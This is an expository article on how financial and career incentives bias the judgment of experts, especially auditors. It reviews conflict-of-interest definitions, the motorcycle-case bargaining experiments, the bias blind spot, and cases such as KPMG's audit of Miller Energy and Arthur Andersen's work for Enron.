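# How financial and career incentives bias expert judgment at the moment of decision

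## What a conflict of interest is and two accounts of how it biases judgment

An expert has a conflict of interest when the duty to judge well competes with a personal stake in the verdict. Auditors, physicians, financial advisers, stock analysts and scientists all work under such conflicts, and since the 1990s psychologists and economists have used experiments and field data to study how these stakes affect judgment. Auditing is the clearest example. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, but the company hires, pays and can fire the auditor, as *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out in MIT Sloan Management Review.

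In 2011 Miller Energy Resources, an oil and gas company in Tennessee, hired the accounting firm KPMG as its outside auditor. Miller had bought properties in Alaska for less than $5 million and listed them in its accounts at roughly $500 million. KPMG had to decide whether to accept that figure while being paid by the company that wanted it accepted. It issued an unqualified opinion, the auditor's statement that the accounts are fair and follow the accounting rules. The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, later alleged that Miller had overstated the properties by more than $400 million. The SEC (2017) then found that KPMG and the partner in charge had not adequately addressed facts they already knew that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation. KPMG neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it gave up all $4,675,680 of its audit fees, with interest, and paid a $1 million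 penalty.

That record doesn't show why KPMG signed. The auditors may have known the figure was wrong and approved it anyway, or they may have convinced themselves it was right. They may also have not understood the subject, which could happen without a conflict of interest. The head of the SEC's Atlanta office said that KPMG had "failed to grasp" how its client valued oil and gas properties. The SEC made a more serious allegation about Miller's previous auditor. According to the Peninsula Clarion's *Miller Energy, two execs charged with inflating the company's value* (2015), the agency accused the leader of that audit team of knowing about significant flaws in the way Miller reported its earnings.

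### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) distinguishes between primary and secondary interests. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) restates the distinction. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as the patient's welfare, sound research, or, for an auditor, accounts that investors can trust. Secondary interests are the other things the professional may want, most obviously money. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one. Most secondary interests are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

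By this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) tells a story about Arthur Andersen, the founder of the accounting firm that later audited Enron. A large client that was inflating its profits demanded a clean report, and Andersen replied that he would not give one for all the money in the city of Chicago. Andersen had a conflict of interest even though he resisted it.

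Professionals often take the phrase "conflict of interest" as an accusation and answer by pointing to their record. Thompson replies that outsiders can rarely work out the motive behind a particular decision, that a serious attempt would be intrusive, and that decision makers are not always fully aware of their own motives. So the rules have to address the situation rather than the motive.

A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted nearly the same definition and distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a doctor who must choose between an infectious patient's confidentiality and another person's safety has a conflict of obligation, because either duty could reasonably be considered primary. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*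 that "conflict of interest" had long had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy, and asks whether to narrow, keep or expand it. The psychological research needs a broad definition because some of the stakes it studies don't involve money.

### What the expert stands to gain

Present pay is the simplest stake. A fixed fee is the same whatever the expert concludes, while contingent pay depends on the verdict or on what follows from it, as when a surgeon earns more by recommending surgery. An ordinary audit fee is nominally fixed, so much of the auditor's stake lies in expected future work. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites evidence that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. It also describes "low-balling", in which a firm offers a cheap audit to win a client who will later pay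 higher fees or buy other services.

Career incentives fall on individuals, and they can be strong even where the firm's own incentive is weak. A large accounting firm can survive the loss of one client, but much of the career of the partner who runs that account may depend on it, and auditors at all levels take jobs with the companies they audit. The Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* lists professional advancement and social recognition among the things that researchers may put ahead of their duties "knowingly or unknowingly". Fung and Thompson give a political example, in which a prime minister controls the salaries and opportunities of many members of parliament.

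Gifts are harder to classify because nobody states what the giver expects in return. Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, argues that even small gifts can matter because they make the recipient feel indebted. He also questions the common rule that a gift to a doctor is acceptable if it benefits patients. A doctor who receives a $100 anatomical model no longer has to buy one and can spend the $100 on a golf bag.

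Loyalty can bias judgment even when no money is involved. An auditor knows the managers and employees a bad report would hurt, but the investors it would protect are mostly strangers, as Moore and Loewenstein note. Conflict-of-interest rules still focus on money. The National Academies committee defends this focus because money is easier to measure than friendship or ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly, though not necessarily more corrupting.

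### Deliberate bias and self-serving bias

In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court refused to withdraw from a case against Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. If people could reasonably think that a justice could be "bought so cheap", he wrote, the country was in deeper trouble than he had imagined. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, use the episode to show that people usually picture a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption. Scalia defended himself against the charge of selling his verdict but did not consider that friendship might have shaped what he sincerely thought.

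His picture belongs to what one can call the deliberate-bias account. The expert knows the right answer, or at least has an honest private estimate, and decides whether to state something else. Economic models of auditing generally start here: the auditor chooses between doing a proper audit and colluding with the managers. In its simplest form the expert slants the verdict when

*B* > *pF* + *M*,

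where *B* is the gain from pleasing the client, *p* the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *M* the discomfort of being dishonest. The Miller case gives a feel for the sizes. KPMG paid about $6.2 million in all. If regulators caught one such audit in ten (an invented figure), the expected cost of signing would be about $620,000, against $4.7 million in fees. This leaves out lawsuits, lost reputation and the cost of doing the audit, but it shows why people who hold this account ask for better monitoring and heavier fines. Even on its own terms there is a catch. Moore and Loewenstein cite a study of a day-care centre that began to fine parents for late collection, after which lateness went up. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. In the notation above, the penalty raised *F* and lowered *M*.

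On the self-serving-bias account, the incentive changes the expert's private estimate without the expert noticing. This happens through motivated reasoning, which is gathering and weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion. Dana borrows the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. An auditor who would like to approve a valuation looks for a report that supports it and stops after finding one. An auditor with no such wish, or the opposite one, also asks what the report measured. Both can truthfully say that they checked. When the first auditor later looks inward for signs of bias, he or she finds none, which helps produce the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself.

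Moore and Loewenstein add a reason why good intentions may not be enough to prevent bias. They argue that self-interest works automatically and fast, whereas professional duty takes deliberate thought, so duty comes into play later, as a correction to a judgment already under way. They do not claim that this holds for every conflict or every person.

Both accounts can be true, even of the same auditor. Moore and colleagues (2006) imagine an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year she excuses something slightly worse, partly to justify her earlier decision, and the year after that she accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will soon fix it. By the fourth year she and the client are actively hiding the past. Her self-serving bias has become deliberate, with no obvious moment when she chose to become corrupt. Moore and colleagues argue that intentional corruption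 is probably the exception, though they also cite Waste Management, where regulators found that the auditor had conspired to hide accurate financial accounts. How common each kind of bias is remains an empirical question, and the two accounts make different predictions.

| | If the bias is deliberate | If the bias is self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| Private belief | Stays accurate while the stated verdict moves | Moves with the stated verdict, even when accuracy pays |
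| Bets on one's own accuracy | The expert avoids betting on the stated verdict | The expert bets on the stated verdict with ordinary confidence, and loses more often |
| Penalties | Bias falls once the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Bias changes little, because the expert sees no offence to avoid |
| Disclosure | Listeners discount the advice, so slanting it pays less, unless the expert exaggerates to compensate | The expert still believes the advice and may press it harder on a sceptical listener |

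The top two rows separate the accounts best. Moore and colleagues tested them in 2010 by having people act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then asking each agent for a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. An agent earned $3 if that valuation came within $3 million of a neutral panel's, and could bet on landing within $1.5 million to earn $6 instead. An agent who had been slanting deliberately should drop the slant in private to earn the money. However, people may repeat a public position in private merely to stay consistent, without believing it. Paying for accuracy gives them a financial reason not to, but does not rule it out.

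The failure of penalties is weaker evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because a distant and unlikely punishment would also do little to deter a calculating liar. The effects of disclosure don't separate the accounts well either, since experts might exaggerate after disclosing whether or not their bias is deliberate. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, also refer to earlier work in which disclosure makes experts feel morally permitted to pursue their interest.

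Studies of these predictions mostly compare groups and report the size of the difference, called the effect size, in a few standard ways. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for its tendency to exaggerate differences in small samples. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. If 60% of one group of auditors approve a valuation and 50% of another group do, the odds are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5.

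### Why ambiguity matters

In one hypothetical case that Moore and colleagues gave to professional auditors, a company pays $200 million for a football team. The team has assets of $10 million and liabilities of $22 million, so its net worth is minus $12 million. The buyer records the $212 million difference between the price and the net worth as goodwill, an asset that represents the value of a business beyond that of its separate parts. But the team loses about $5 million a year and will probably never make a profit, so whether the goodwill is really worth $212 million is a matter of judgment, not arithmetic.

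An ambiguous case helps a deliberately biased auditor because nobody can prove the lie, which lowers *p*. A sincere auditor needs the ambiguity to find the convenient answer believable. An old experiment by van Avermaet, which Dana describes, shows how ambiguity lets people favor themselves. People filled out questionnaires and then divided money between themselves and an absent partner. Those who had worked longer and completed more than the partner kept about twice as much as they gave, dividing the money by merit. Those who had worked half as long and completed half as much kept about half, dividing it equally. Almost everyone sent something, so they were not simply taking all they could, but they tended to apply whichever principle paid them more. The result fits both accounts, since the participants might have believed in the principle or merely used it as an excuse.

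Thompson includes the same point in his test of how severe a conflict is. The more discretion a professional has, the more room there is for improper influence, so a conflict is generally worse in a principal investigator than in a laboratory technician. The point also helps explain part of the Miller case, because an auditor could sincerely err in the client's favour when judging the value of an Alaskan oil field. But KPMG also missed that Miller had counted certain fixed assets twice, which is wrong under any interpretation of the evidence, so careless work explains that failure better than self-serving interpretation does.

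Stricter accounting standards would leave less room for judgment, but perhaps still enough for bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article that judgment can be biased even when there is very little ambiguity, according to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web. Audits of estimates still go wrong. In *Sanctions against Forvis Mazars LLP and Mr David Allen* (2026), the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, reported serious failings in an audit of expected credit losses, which are estimates of how much borrowers will fail to repay. It had told the firm in 2020 to improve its handling of judgments in that area. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) lists lack of scepticism among the recurring themes of its concluded audit investigations. These findings don't establish that self-interest was the cause, because auditors can also lack scepticism through haste or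 inexperience.

### Bias at the moment of decision

Suppose an auditor in KPMG's position sincerely persuaded herself that the oil fields were worth hundreds of millions. Her stake may have biased only that one judgment, in which case she would value similar fields realistically a month later for a client who wanted to buy them cheaply. Or she may have come to believe that such fields are worth that much, in which case she would repeat the error in work where she has no stake. Changing who pays her would remove the momentary bias but do little to correct the lasting false belief, which calls for better evidence or training.

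Experimenters can separate the two accounts by removing the stake and asking for the judgment again, or by varying when people learn that they have a stake. Dana reads the research on timing as showing that self-serving bias enters while people seek and weigh evidence. A momentary bias can still become lasting, because people tend to bring their beliefs into line with positions they have taken and find it hard to take a fresh look at facts they first read as partisans.

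Dana also describes a 1996 study of hospital doctors who had attended a lecture sponsored by a drug company. They were more likely than their colleagues to name the company's drug as the treatment of choice, and many could not remember the lecture. Those doctors seem to have kept a belief after forgetting its source, although a sound lecture about a good drug would have had the same effect.

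## The 1990s experiments on sincere self-serving judgment

In the 1970s critics argued that psychologists had not shown that wishes affect reasoning, because every experiment that seemed to show it could also be explained by people reasoning from what they already believed. For example, an auditor who has found nineteen of her last twenty clients honest has good reason to trust the twenty-first, and would do so whoever paid her. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered the critics by describing how wishes could affect reasoning through ordinary thought processes.

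The process starts when someone wants to reach a particular conclusion, such as that a client's figures are sound. She searches her memory for facts and rules that would support it, and may combine them into new beliefs. She then weighs the evidence by the standards that came to mind, which tend to favor that conclusion. But she also wants to be rational, so she needs a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If she can build one, she accepts the conclusion, and if the evidence against it is too strong, she gives it up. The process feels objective to her because she doesn't notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to.

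Some of Kunda's most direct evidence concerns memory. She and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. People who had come to value introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. But extraverts who had been led to value introversion still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. People were also more likely to call themselves above average on a trait with several possible meanings than on a precise one, and less likely to do so once the experimenters supplied a definition.

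What people want to believe also affects how hard they look for faults, as in Gilovich's contrast between "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?" Dana describes a test of this by Dawson and colleagues (2002). They used a logic puzzle in which people check a rule by choosing which information to reveal. Most people, even highly educated ones, choose information that could confirm the rule and neglect information that could refute it. Participants did better when the rule implied something they did not want to believe, such as their own early death. The critics of the 1970s might reply that such a rule is also surprising, and that people sensibly check surprising claims harder.

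Wanting to be accurate can improve judgment. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. The expectation helped only if it came before they saw the evidence, apparently because people who learned afterwards had already taken the evidence in carelessly. But careful attention does not guarantee a fair judgment. In another study, people who expected to date one of three strangers paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also liked them better. An auditor could similarly study a client's accounts closely and still come away with too favourable a view.

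### The motorcycle case

Trials are expensive, so two sides that expect similar outcomes at trial should settle and share the savings, yet many fail to. In one influential economic model, settlement fails because of random error, when the plaintiff happens to overestimate the strength of the case or the defendant happens to underestimate it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether the errors were self-serving instead.

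Pairs of graduate students in business, law and public policy read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had thirty minutes to agree on a payment. A judge had read the same materials and chosen an award, which would apply if the pair failed to agree.

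According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the driver began with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the students. Every five minutes both sides submitted a bid, and if the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never agreed, each side paid $25,000 in fees, and the driver also paid the judge's award of $30,560. If a pair settled at $30,000 in the first round, the motorcyclist would have left with $3 and the driver with $7. If they held out to the end, they would have left with about $0.56 and $4.44, half as much in total.

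Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus, which was a small incentive to answer honestly. But the guesses were secret and had no effect on the negotiation, so students had no financial reason to slant them.

The experimenters then varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they opened the file. Others found out just before the negotiation, after they had read the file and written down their guesses.

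According to McAdams (1998), who reviews the experiment in an encyclopedia of law and economics, 72% of pairs settled when the students knew their side before reading the case file, and 94% settled when they learned it afterward. The two sides' guesses at the award differed only when the students knew their side first. In an earlier version of the experiment, published in 1993, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the drivers', and their figures for a fair settlement averaged $17,709 more.

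The students who learned their side late showed no gap, but they had made their guesses before they had a side to favour, so only chance could have produced one. The settlement rates are better evidence. By the time they negotiated, all the students had a side, the same money at stake and the same reasons to bargain hard. As Dana points out, this makes it hard to blame most of the failures to settle on competitiveness or poor tactics. The 1993 experiment could not rule out such explanations. Pairs with wider gaps had settled less often, but that may have been because stubborn people both overrate their case and refuse to compromise.

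However, the students who learned their side late had both read the file and written down an estimate before they had a stake. They may have found it awkward to abandon a neutral figure once they had committed to it. The experiment can't separate the effect of that commitment from the effect of reading the file without a stake. Later researchers returned to the question of when an incentive has to arrive to bias judgment.

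Other experiments support the idea that the bias enters through how people interpret evidence. Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) reports that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, which is consistent with Kunda's account of memory. Loewenstein and Moore's *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) shows that giving both sides more information can make a dispute worse. Bargainers' expectations moved closer together when the information they shared had one obvious interpretation, but when it was open to several, their expectations moved further apart and they took longer to settle.

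### A replication with a much smaller effect

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again less common when people knew their side before reading the case, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares the credibility of rival hypotheses given the new data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this to the smaller effect they observed under tight laboratory control, and consider the replication a success.

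That verdict seems generous, because although the direction of the result held up, the original difference of 22 percentage points is probably not a good guide to the effect's usual size. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that how people weighed the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect of knowing their side early. This fits motivated reasoning, but such an analysis can't fully establish causation. In the 1995 design, for instance, the students rated the arguments after negotiating, so a bitter negotiation could have made their ratings more one-sided.

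### Warnings failed and listing weaknesses helped

In one experiment reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), telling bargainers about the bias, an obvious remedy if it is sincere, had no effect on its size or on how often they settled. The experimenters had tested the bargainers to make sure they understood the description. The bargainers learned to expect bias from their opponents, but most thought themselves immune, and those who admitted to some bias greatly underestimated it.

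*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a more demanding exercise, which worked better. The study gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of MBA students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. After reading the file, half the students had to write down the weaknesses in their own side's case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
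| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The experiment was small, and the percentages represent nine failures without the list and one with it. The students who wrote the list still disagreed about the award, but their errors no longer consistently favoured their own side.

The writing may not explain the whole effect. The instructions also told the motorcyclists that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told the drivers that judges often award more than defendants expect, which strongly hinted at how to revise their guesses. Students may also have sensed what the experimenters hoped to see, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a general warning about bias had no effect, and similar exercises in considering the opposite view had reduced other biases,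 such as overconfidence. Finding specific faults in one's own case therefore probably contributed. In Gilovich's terms, the exercise made people ask "Must I believe this?" of a conclusion they liked.

### The bias blind spot

The bargainers who saw bias only in their opponents showed what Pronin, Lin and Ross named the bias blind spot in 2002. In the studies Dana summarises, people read descriptions of biases and rated how susceptible they were compared with other people. On average they considered themselves less biased than the average American, their classmates and fellow travellers at an airport. Any one of them could have been right, but a group can't be less biased than its own average. Many still insisted that their ratings were objective after reading how bias could have affected them.

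Later studies found that people conclude they are unbiased by examining their own thoughts. They can't examine a colleague's thoughts, so they judge by the situation and suspect bias if the colleague's opinion suits the colleague's interests. Teaching people about bias can widen this difference, because it gives them more to look for in others. Similarly, in a 2001 survey of medical residents that Dana cites, 61% said drug promotions did not influence their own practice, but only 16% believed the same of other physicians.

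The blind spot matters for policy because professions often write their own rules on conflicts of interest. Loewenstein became interested when he heard objections to a hospital's new policy and wondered whether they would sound ridiculous in another field. He, Zachariah Sharek and Robert Schoen then surveyed physicians, financial planners and a comparably educated control group. Medical Xpress' *Physicians are biased when evaluating medical conflict of interest policies* (2012) describes the study. The researchers randomly presented the same policy as a rule about either doctors and drug companies or planners and the firms that market investments. Participants rated how reasonable the policy was, then read and rated objections to it.

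Physicians disliked the policy when it applied to medicine and found the objections to it largely reasonable, but they supported it when it applied to financial planning. Financial planners did the reverse. The control group approved of the policy in both settings and dismissed the objections.

Sharek concluded that people with a vested interest are biased without knowing it. The study is better evidence that they are biased than that they are unaware of it. A physician might knowingly oppose a rule because it would cost her money, and the study did not pay her to give an honest opinion, as the $1 bonus did in the motorcycle case. Professionals also know more about how a rule would work in their own field, and might see real drawbacks that the control group missed. However, professionals who see real drawbacks in their own field should at least suspect that similar ones exist in other fields.

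### Students are not experts

Most of the bargaining evidence comes from students who had only a few dollars or some course credit at stake. An experienced professional might judge better, and might try harder when an error could end her career. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience removes the bias, because a litigant would have to go to trial many times and do worse than expected before suspecting his own judgment, and even then he could blame unfair judges. Stark and Milyavsky, who tested 468 students from twelve US law schools in the role of counsel, report that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness in practising lawyers as well as in law students.

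There is also some evidence from real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards, which often argue about pay by pointing to salaries in comparable towns. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* recounts that Loewenstein and Babcock wrote to union leaders and school board presidents across Pennsylvania and asked each to list the towns they considered comparable. The answers showed a self-serving bias, which was associated with failed negotiations. Autor points out that these negotiators may have been answering strategically, and that some other factor could have produced both the different lists and the strikes. The field study therefore had the experienced negotiators and real stakes that the laboratory experiments lacked, but it did not have their random assignment or their evidence that the bias was sincere.

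Another objection is that lawyers, union leaders and students playing a motorcyclist are all advocates, whose role is to favour one side, whereas auditors and doctors are supposed to be impartial. Professional duty might restrain their bias, or it might only make them more confident that they have none. To settle this, researchers would have to test professionals on judgments from their own field while reminding them of their duty to be neutral. They would also have to randomly assign whose interests each professional served, so that differences in knowledge or character couldn't explain the result. And they would have to ask for private opinions and pay enough for accuracy to make deliberately slanted answers expensive.

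## Auditors and other experts hired by the party they judge, 1997 to 2013

In 1997 Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein applied the results of the bargaining experiments to auditing. They argued in MIT Sloan Management Review that auditors cannot be objective while the companies they audit hire, pay and fire them, and that audits will therefore sometimes fail "even with the most honest auditors". They attributed most failures to self-serving bias rather than collusion, and argued that a code of ethics that forbids auditors to *knowingly* misrepresent facts doesn't address this bias.

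They thought the auditor's working conditions made the bias worse. She may lose the client at once if her opinion is critical, while a lawsuit over a lenient one may come years later or never. Companies also tend to decline gradually, so she can get used to each small irregularity before the next one appears. And by the 1990s accounting firms expected their partners to bring in revenue, and often forced out those who didn't.

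Their main example was Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores that overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years while Coopers & Lybrand audited it. Investors who sued the auditors said that the partner in charge had missed out on extra profit-sharing in 1988 because he sold too few of the firm's services. The next year he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. If the investors were right, his incentive came more from his career than from the audit fee. But the jury found the firm liable for fraud, so the case is an awkward example of honest error.

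The word "impossible" also overstated the evidence, which came largely from the motorcycle case. The students in that case were biased on average, but many of them could still have judged well.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

By 1999 the large accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, according to Moore and colleagues (2006). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) reported that General Electric paid KPMG $24 million for its audit and more than three times that for other work. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban auditors from selling some of these services to the companies they audited.

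Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, urged the SEC to go further and eliminate the conflicts altogether, and to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions". Their opening example doesn't support that advice very well. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had kept investments in companies the firm audited, although the rule against it was plain and they knew regulators would be checking. A theory of ambiguous evidence isn't needed to explain these violations, and stronger sanctions seem like a reasonable response.

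The accounting firms lobbied hard against the proposal, and forty-six members of Congress wrote to or called Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, to question it. Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, sent Levitt a letter arguing that Arthur Andersen should remain free to both audit and advise Enron. Moore and colleagues report that David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account, had actually written the letter. Levitt gave way, and later called this the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC. The final rule restricted some services and required most public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit work.

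The rule took effect on 5 February 2001. The next day Andersen met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. It estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that it could manage the risks of Enron's business practices, and kept the client, according to Fox News (2015). Within a year Enron had lowered its previously reported profits by about $650 million and gone bankrupt. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the suggestion that the fees had made the firm less vigilant, *CFO* reported.

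Andersen clearly knew that Enron was risky. It is harder to say whether it sincerely believed the risks were manageable, because $100 million a year could make such a vague conclusion convincing. Senior management overruled recommendations on Enron from the internal group responsible for holding auditors to professional standards. So people in the same firm with less at stake in the account judged the situation differently, though as specialists in accounting standards they might have been stricter anyway.

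A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts that the firm gave up its licences to practise and that the Supreme Court overturned the verdict too late to save the business. The conviction concerned the firm's conduct during the investigation, so it does little to explain why the audits had gone wrong.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same year, removing some but not all of auditors' incentives to please their clients.

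| Incentive | What the Act and later rules changed | What they left |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting fees | Banned many non-audit services for audit clients | Tax services, and exemptions that the new regulator can grant |
| Being rehired | Gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of managers | The company still pays the auditor and can still replace it |
| Familiarity | Made the lead partner rotate every five years | The same firm can stay indefinitely |
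| Jobs with the client | Barred a firm from auditing a company for a year if one of its top officers came from the audit team | Most other moves between auditor and client |
| Contingent fees | Banned fees that depend on a result | The prospect of future fees |
| Penalties | Created a board to inspect and punish audit firms, and raised criminal penalties for fraud | Penalties still depend on someone detecting the failure |

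The new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board banned contingent fees, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, the ban also covers indirect payments from other parties.

Moore and colleagues (2006) considered the Act badly inadequate. Their criticism is partly unfair, because they describe the one-year rule on jobs as a limit on auditors hiring from clients, when it limits clients hiring from auditors, and they propose letting the audit committee choose the auditor, which the Act already required of listed companies. Their other proposals would have gone well beyond the Act. A company would hire an audit firm for a fixed period of perhaps five years, could not fire it before then, and would afterward have to change firms. Auditors would also make independent assessments instead of ratifying the client's. Alternatively, companies would buy insurance against errors in their accounts,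 and the insurers, who would lose money on a lenient audit, would hire the auditors.

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, thought it more prudent to see how the existing requirements worked before making companies change audit firms. The European Union made such changes compulsory in 2014, generally after ten years.

### Auditors approving doubtful accounts

The argument still lacked an experiment that varied whom professional auditors worked for until Moore and colleagues (2010) ran one. Their 139 participants had all recently moved from Andersen to one of the four large firms that remained after its collapse, and they had an average of five years' experience.

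Each auditor read five hypothetical cases that had no clear answer under the accounting rules. In one, a sporting goods retailer sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income in the first year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were appraising the company for an outside investor. The auditors said whether they accepted the company's accounting and gave their own figure.

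Out of five doubtful cases, auditors working for the company approved its accounts in an average of 1.45 (29%), and those working for an investor in 1.05 (21%; *p* = .037). The difference is about 0.37 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of about 1.5. This is a small shift, but the clients were hypothetical, nothing was at stake, and nobody would ask the auditors to justify their decisions.

The profession had learned of the experiment years earlier, from a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. *Paper's findings not new to profession*, in Accounting Today, reported that auditors were "30 percent more likely" to approve the accounts if they imagined working for the client. That relative increase sounds larger than eight percentage points, but it is much the same result.

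The auditors' own figures give weaker evidence. They leaned towards the company by about 0.3 standard deviations when it was the employer, but Moore and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. Their *F* statistic of 4.07 doesn't match their *p*-value of .081, since an *F* of 4.07 would give a *p* of about .046. The error is probably in the *F*, because the printed averages and spreads imply an *F* of roughly 3.4 and a *p* of about .07 if the two groups were about equal in size. The same calculation closely reproduces the *F* for the approval rates, giving 4.44 against the printed 4.45.

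The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether auditors working for a company became too lenient or those working for an investor became too strict. Auditors rejected about seven in ten of the accounts even when the company had hired them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that independence is impossible. But they were unusually suspicious. The cases were deliberately borderline, the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and some participants worried that Andersen's fate reflected badly on them. Years of experience made no measurable difference to the answers.

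### Private valuations when accuracy pays

The other two experiments used members of the public to separate money from personal ties, which usually occur together in a real audit. Each had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Each group negotiated the sale of E-Settle, an online company that resolves disputes, which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. Each agent advised publicly and then gave the private valuation described earlier, with its bonus for accuracy.

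In the experiment on money, the private valuations of sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and those of buyers' agents $9.8 million, a very large gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

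Moore and colleagues varied the agents' pay. Some got a fixed $9. Others got $3 plus 50 cents for each million dollars by which the price moved in their side's favour. A third group got $3 plus whatever future business, worth up to $10, the buyer or seller chose to give them afterwards, much as an accounting firm hopes for more work from its client. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations or on the gap between the two sides.

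The hope of future business did seem to change what agents said in public. Only 17% of the agents who hoped for it endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. When the agents hoping for business suggested changes, about two-thirds of their suggestions were to take a more extreme position, so they seem to have tried to prove their value by advocating more strongly for the client.

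The agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a high or low price and could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet they still leaned towards their own side. So a financial stake in the price isn't necessary for this kind of bias, and removing contingent pay may leave much of it in place. But the result doesn't show that money has no effect. With 56 agents spread over two roles and three pay schemes, each combination had only nine or ten people. A rough calculation from the reported spreads gives a margin of error of around $8 million when comparing the gap between buyers' and sellers' agents under two pay schemes. That is as large as the whole gap, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect. The payments were also tiny. An agent on performance pay earned $2.50 for moving the price by $5 million, less than the bonus for an accurate private valuation.

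In the experiment on personal ties, all agents got a fixed $9. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, a gap of about one standard deviation. The bias did not differ significantly with the closeness of the relationship. It averaged $1.4 million among agents who never met their client and $3.5 million among the others (*p* = .11 for the difference).

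Of these agents, 57% bet that their own valuations were accurate, but only 25% of all the agents had valuations close enough to win. The self-serving account predicts this result.

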